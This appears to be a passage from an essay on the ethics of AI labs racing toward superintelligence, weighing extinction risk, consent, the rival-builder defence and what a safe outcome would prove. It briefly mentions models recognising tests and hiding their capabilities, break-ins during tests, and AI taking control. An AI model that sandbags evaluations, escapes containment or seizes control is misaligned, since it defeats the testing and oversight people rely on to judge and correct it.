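Häggström's essay on the taxi ride is dated the day before OpenAI released its model GPT-5 in August 2025. No catastrophe followed the release, but this doesn't refute him, because he never predicted one.

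Häggström names three differences between the taxi driver and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Nobody knows the odds for a new AI model, the stakes are far higher, and the driver asked his passengers, while Altman asked almost none of the eight billion people whose lives he might be risking. Häggström thinks all three give Altman a stronger duty to hold back. The point about stakes is less clear than he suggests, because a model like GPT-5 might also do much more good than saving five minutes.

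Häggström acknowledges that consent is difficult too. Doctors need a patient's informed consent before they operate, but if everyone affected by a large engineering project could veto it, no such project could go ahead. If only some people's consent counts, others bear the risk without agreeing to it. Häggström therefore asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. No such election has taken place, and using a chatbot doesn't amount to agreeing that its maker may risk the user's life, let alone the lives of people who have never used one.

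Häggström then considers how large a risk could be acceptable. Even a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people means 8,000 deaths on average. He takes that figure seriously but doesn't think it settles the matter, because philosophers still disagree about multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses. By the same method, it might be wrong even to cross the street, since any small act has a tiny chance of starting a chain of events that ends in a world war.

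For larger risks, he borrows an idea from *Should GPT exist?* by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. A person's "Faust parameter" is the highest probability of extinction they would accept for continued AI development. Aaronson put his own at 2%, which is equivalent to 160 million deaths on average, but he argued that other dangers also threaten humanity and that AI might save us from them. Suppose those dangers carry a 6% chance of extinction and advanced AI would halve it. AI would then remove three percentage points of extinction risk and add two.

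Häggström declines to give his own Faust parameter, but he says it is far below the present risk, which he judges to be well into double-digit percentages. He thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they release anything.

He also warns against applying the parameter to one model at a time. If a 2% risk is acceptable for GPT-5, it is presumably acceptable for GPT-6 and for each competing model. The chance of surviving *n* independent releases, each with a 2% risk, is 0.98ⁿ. This chance first falls below one half after 35 releases, when it is 49.3% and extinction is more likely than not. To keep the total risk over 35 releases at 2%, each release could carry a risk of only about 1 in 1,700.

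This doesn't count against Aaronson, whose 2% was for AI development as a whole. The calculation also assumes that the risks are independent, and they may not be. If the danger depends on a single unknown fact, such as whether a standard method of alignment works on superintelligence, 35 releases could carry little more risk than one, just as repeating the Trinity test would have added little to the risk of igniting the atmosphere. But later models will be more capable, so the risk per release could rise. The warning holds in either case, because a company that considers only its next model has no reason to notice the total risk of the series.

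The companies test their models before release, but Häggström thinks these tests can't provide the assurance he asks for. Testers can try only a small fraction of the situations a model will encounter. A capable model might also recognise a test and hide what it can do. And a dangerous model already endangers the people testing it, a worry that looks more reasonable since the break-ins of 2026, which all happened during tests.

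### What the benefits could justify

Developers can reply that Häggström underrates the good that AI could do. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has forecast that AI could eliminate all disease in about a decade. Drug developers find this wildly optimistic, according to Ball, but even a much smaller success would matter a great deal to people who are ill now.

Suppose that superintelligence would prevent 30 million deaths a year, roughly half of all deaths in the world. Each year of delay would then mean 30 million more deaths, which is a very strong reason to hurry. A 10% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 million deaths on average, so the benefits would make up for it after about 27 years.

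That calculation compares building superintelligence now with never building it, but a developer could also build it later. Waiting five years would result in 150 million deaths. If safety research during those years cut the risk from 10% to 8%, though, the wait would also prevent 160 million expected deaths. A larger reduction would strengthen the case for waiting, as would counting years of life lost instead of deaths, because extinction would kill children as well as the old and the sick.

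Someone with an incurable cancer might still prefer the gamble, since she has less than five years to live. That is a good reason for her to accept the risk, but it doesn't justify exposing a healthy child to a 10% chance of death for her benefit. The argument for hurrying is more convincing if waiting wouldn't reduce the risk, either because researchers can learn to align powerful systems only by building them or because someone less careful would use the time to get ahead.

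Carlsmith doesn't think benefits such as better medicine and faster economic growth currently justify the risk. He thinks even a purely selfish person would probably do better to wait a few years. In his view, the only viable defence of building superintelligence is that someone else will build it anyway.

### Rivals who would build it anyway

This defence has shaped the industry. According to Häggström, the founders of OpenAI partly distrusted DeepMind, and the founders of Anthropic and xAI distrusted OpenAI. Coxon said that Anthropic was racing to reach superintelligence first because it believed it was the only responsible lab (Chivers 2026, *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*). Häggström counts this reasoning among the causes of the race, along with overconfidence and market incentives, but warns that explaining a behaviour doesn't excuse it.

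A developer may sometimes be excused for imposing a risk if doing so lowers the total risk. Suppose a careful company knows that a rival is going to build superintelligence, with a 15% chance of killing everyone. If the careful company joins in, it can develop better safety methods, share them and persuade governments to require them. This would lower the total risk to 10%, including any danger from its own systems. On average, joining would save 400 million lives.

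We can picture this as 100 possible worlds that fit the company's evidence equally well. The figures below are one way of getting from 15% to 10%.

| Number of worlds | If the company stays out | If the company joins |
|---|---|---|
| 82 | Safe | Safe |
| 8 | Catastrophe | Safe |
| 3 | Safe | Catastrophe |
| 7 | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |

Joining prevents the catastrophe in eight worlds and causes it in three. If the company has no better option, joining may well be permissible, and everyone alive has some reason to welcome it, because it lowers each person's chance of being killed. This partly answers the objection about consent.

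Suppose the company joins and the catastrophe happens. In seven of the ten worlds where it does, the rival would have caused it anyway. In the other three, the company caused a disaster that would not otherwise have happened, so joining was terribly wrong in the fact-relative sense. But the company couldn't have known which world it was in, and its evidence favoured joining in all of them. If joining was permissible given that evidence, the disaster doesn't change that. For the same reason, Jill would have done nothing wrong by giving John the safe drug if he had turned out to have an undetectable allergy to it.

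However, this defence works only if the rival would build the system anyway and the company's risk estimate includes the pressure its own entry puts on the rival. If joining makes the rival hurry and cut corners, the total risk could rise from 15% to 18% instead of falling to 10%, and a company that wants to join has an obvious motive to overlook this.

The company must also have no better alternative. Suppose its rival is just as careful and reasons the same way, and the risk would be only 1% if both stayed out. Each company is then right to build if the other will, but each would do far better to stay out if it could rely on the other to do the same. Both therefore have a strong reason to seek a verifiable agreement to stay out. A company that turns down such an agreement can hardly keep using its rival as an excuse.

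A company may also have helped to start the race it now complains about. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson recalls friends asking how he could defend OpenAI, where he was then working on safety, when it had drawn Google into the kind of race they had all hoped to avoid. Starting a race may be a serious wrong, but like the failure of Zimmerman's doctor to check for roadworks, it doesn't determine what the company should do now.

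Some philosophers would resist the defence even if all the figures were right. Bernard Williams described a chemist called George who is offered a job developing chemical weapons. George hates the work, but if he refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the post and make faster progress. Williams thought it far from obvious that George should accept, because each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves. This seems a good reason for George to refuse when his refusal makes a modest difference, but it is much harder to accept as a reason when refusing would lead to 400 million more deaths on average.

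### Carlsmith's position

Carlsmith accepts a version of the rival-builder defence, although he thinks Anthropic may play an important part in destroying humanity. He was unsure, but judged that the company probably does more good than harm because it can study dangerous models closely, publish what it learns and support regulation. He also thought a safety researcher could be right to work at a company that does more harm than good, if the researcher's own work helps. He took a job helping to design the character and values of Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

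He also wrote that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on every living person. He thinks a wiser and better coordinated world would not let any company, including Anthropic, develop superintelligence given what we know now. He supports a global system of restraint to prevent it, but he doesn't conclude that Anthropic should shut down while others continue.

These two views are consistent, because one is about what the rules should allow and the other is about what a person should do when those rules don't exist. Someone can believe that the law should ban private armies and still hire guards in a city where every other merchant has them. Joining the race could also be pro tanto wrong, because it exposes people to a danger they never agreed to, but justified overall because it prevents a greater danger. Those people would then still have a complaint against the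 company, even if it made the best choice available.

The position's practical weakness is that it depends on estimates that outsiders cannot easily check. Carlsmith admits that colleagues and money can distort the judgement of people who work at an AI company, and that people can use the rival-builder argument to disguise a wish to take part. He thinks a time may come when Anthropic ought to drop out of the race, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

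### What the absence of a catastrophe would show

If superintelligence arrives and nobody dies, its developers will probably say this vindicates them. The strength of that claim depends on why nothing went wrong.

A developer may avoid catastrophe because its own work made the system safe. Suppose a developer starts with an 80% chance of solving alignment in time, and if it fails but builds the system anyway, the chance of catastrophe is 50%. The total risk at the start is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%. If the developer then finds the solution, it deserves great credit, and building the system is no longer reckless. But this doesn't show that it was right to commit to building the system at the start, when there was still a 10% chance of killing everyone.

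The risk a developer imposed depends largely on whether it would have stopped if it had failed to make the system safe. If it would have, the risk was never close to 10%, because the dangerous system would not have been built. This developer is like a taxi driver who heads for a raised bridge while asking the operator to lower it, ready to brake if the operator refuses. A developer that would have built the system anyway is like a driver who makes the same request but has no intention of braking. The operator may lower the bridge for both, so we can't tell from the outcome which kind of driver we had.

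Alternatively, the developer may have been lucky. In the same example, it had a one in ten chance of failing to solve alignment, building the system and still avoiding a catastrophe. Of every 90 worlds that survive, 80 do so because the developer solved alignment and 10 because it was lucky. Such luck is not evidence in the developer's favour, and anyone who finds out about it should treat the episode as a near miss.

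The danger may also never have existed, as with the fear that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Ball and Marcus would then have been right about the facts, and the people who wanted to stop would have been asking the world to give up years of benefits for nothing. But the developers could not take credit for the safe outcome, and any who believed the risk was grave would still have been willing to take it.

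The absence of a catastrophe doesn't show whether the safeguards prevented one or the danger was never there. Records of dangerous behaviour that the safeguards caught would suggest that the developers' work mattered, as would hostile behaviour from isolated copies tested without the safeguards. If those copies were harmless, there may never have been any danger. Finding out would require something like Anthropic's reruns of its research model.

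If a company joined the race to hold back a rival, a good outcome is weak evidence that joining made any difference. In the earlier table, 90 of the 100 worlds are safe after it joins, and in 82 of those everyone would have survived without it. So if the company later claims to have saved the world, there is only about a 9% chance that it did (8 ÷ 90). Joining could still have been the right decision.

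The releases so far are even weaker evidence about superintelligence, because people who fear it would also have expected most of today's models to cause no global catastrophe. Häggström thinks the companies' tests appear to have worked mainly because no model has yet been capable enough to seriously challenge them, and Hubinger also rates the risk from current models as low.

A developer that hopes to be justified in retrospect, like Williams's Gauguin, could not rely on people being glad of what it had done. Many would be glad, and a parent whose child had recovered thanks to a drug designed by AI could hardly wish that nobody had built the system. But they would be just as glad if the developer had taken a 50% risk of catastrophe and got lucky, so their gladness, like the young mother's, is no evidence that the decision was right.

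### Verdicts that only survivors can give

If the taxi falls into the canal, relatives, police officers and judges can still condemn the driver. Human extinction would leave nobody to judge the developers, so people can look back on their decision only if extinction didn't happen.

Suppose AI developers take a 10% risk of human extinction in each of 100 worlds, and a 50% risk in each of another 100. People will survive in about 90 of the first group and 50 of the second. If the survivors judge by results, they will approve of the developers in all of these worlds, including those where the developers took a 50% risk of killing everyone.

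Gauguin risked becoming a failed painter who knew he had ruined his family's life for nothing. A developer that gambles with extinction doesn't face that risk, because if it loses, nobody will be left to feel regret or assign blame. Outcomes could therefore seem to justify the gamble but never discredit it, so they can't be used to tell good decisions from bad ones.

If AI killed everyone, nobody would be left to judge the developers, so people can condemn the risk on behalf of those it would kill only before anyone knows the result. If AI took control but left survivors, as Christiano fears it might, they could judge the developers, though perhaps not do much about it.
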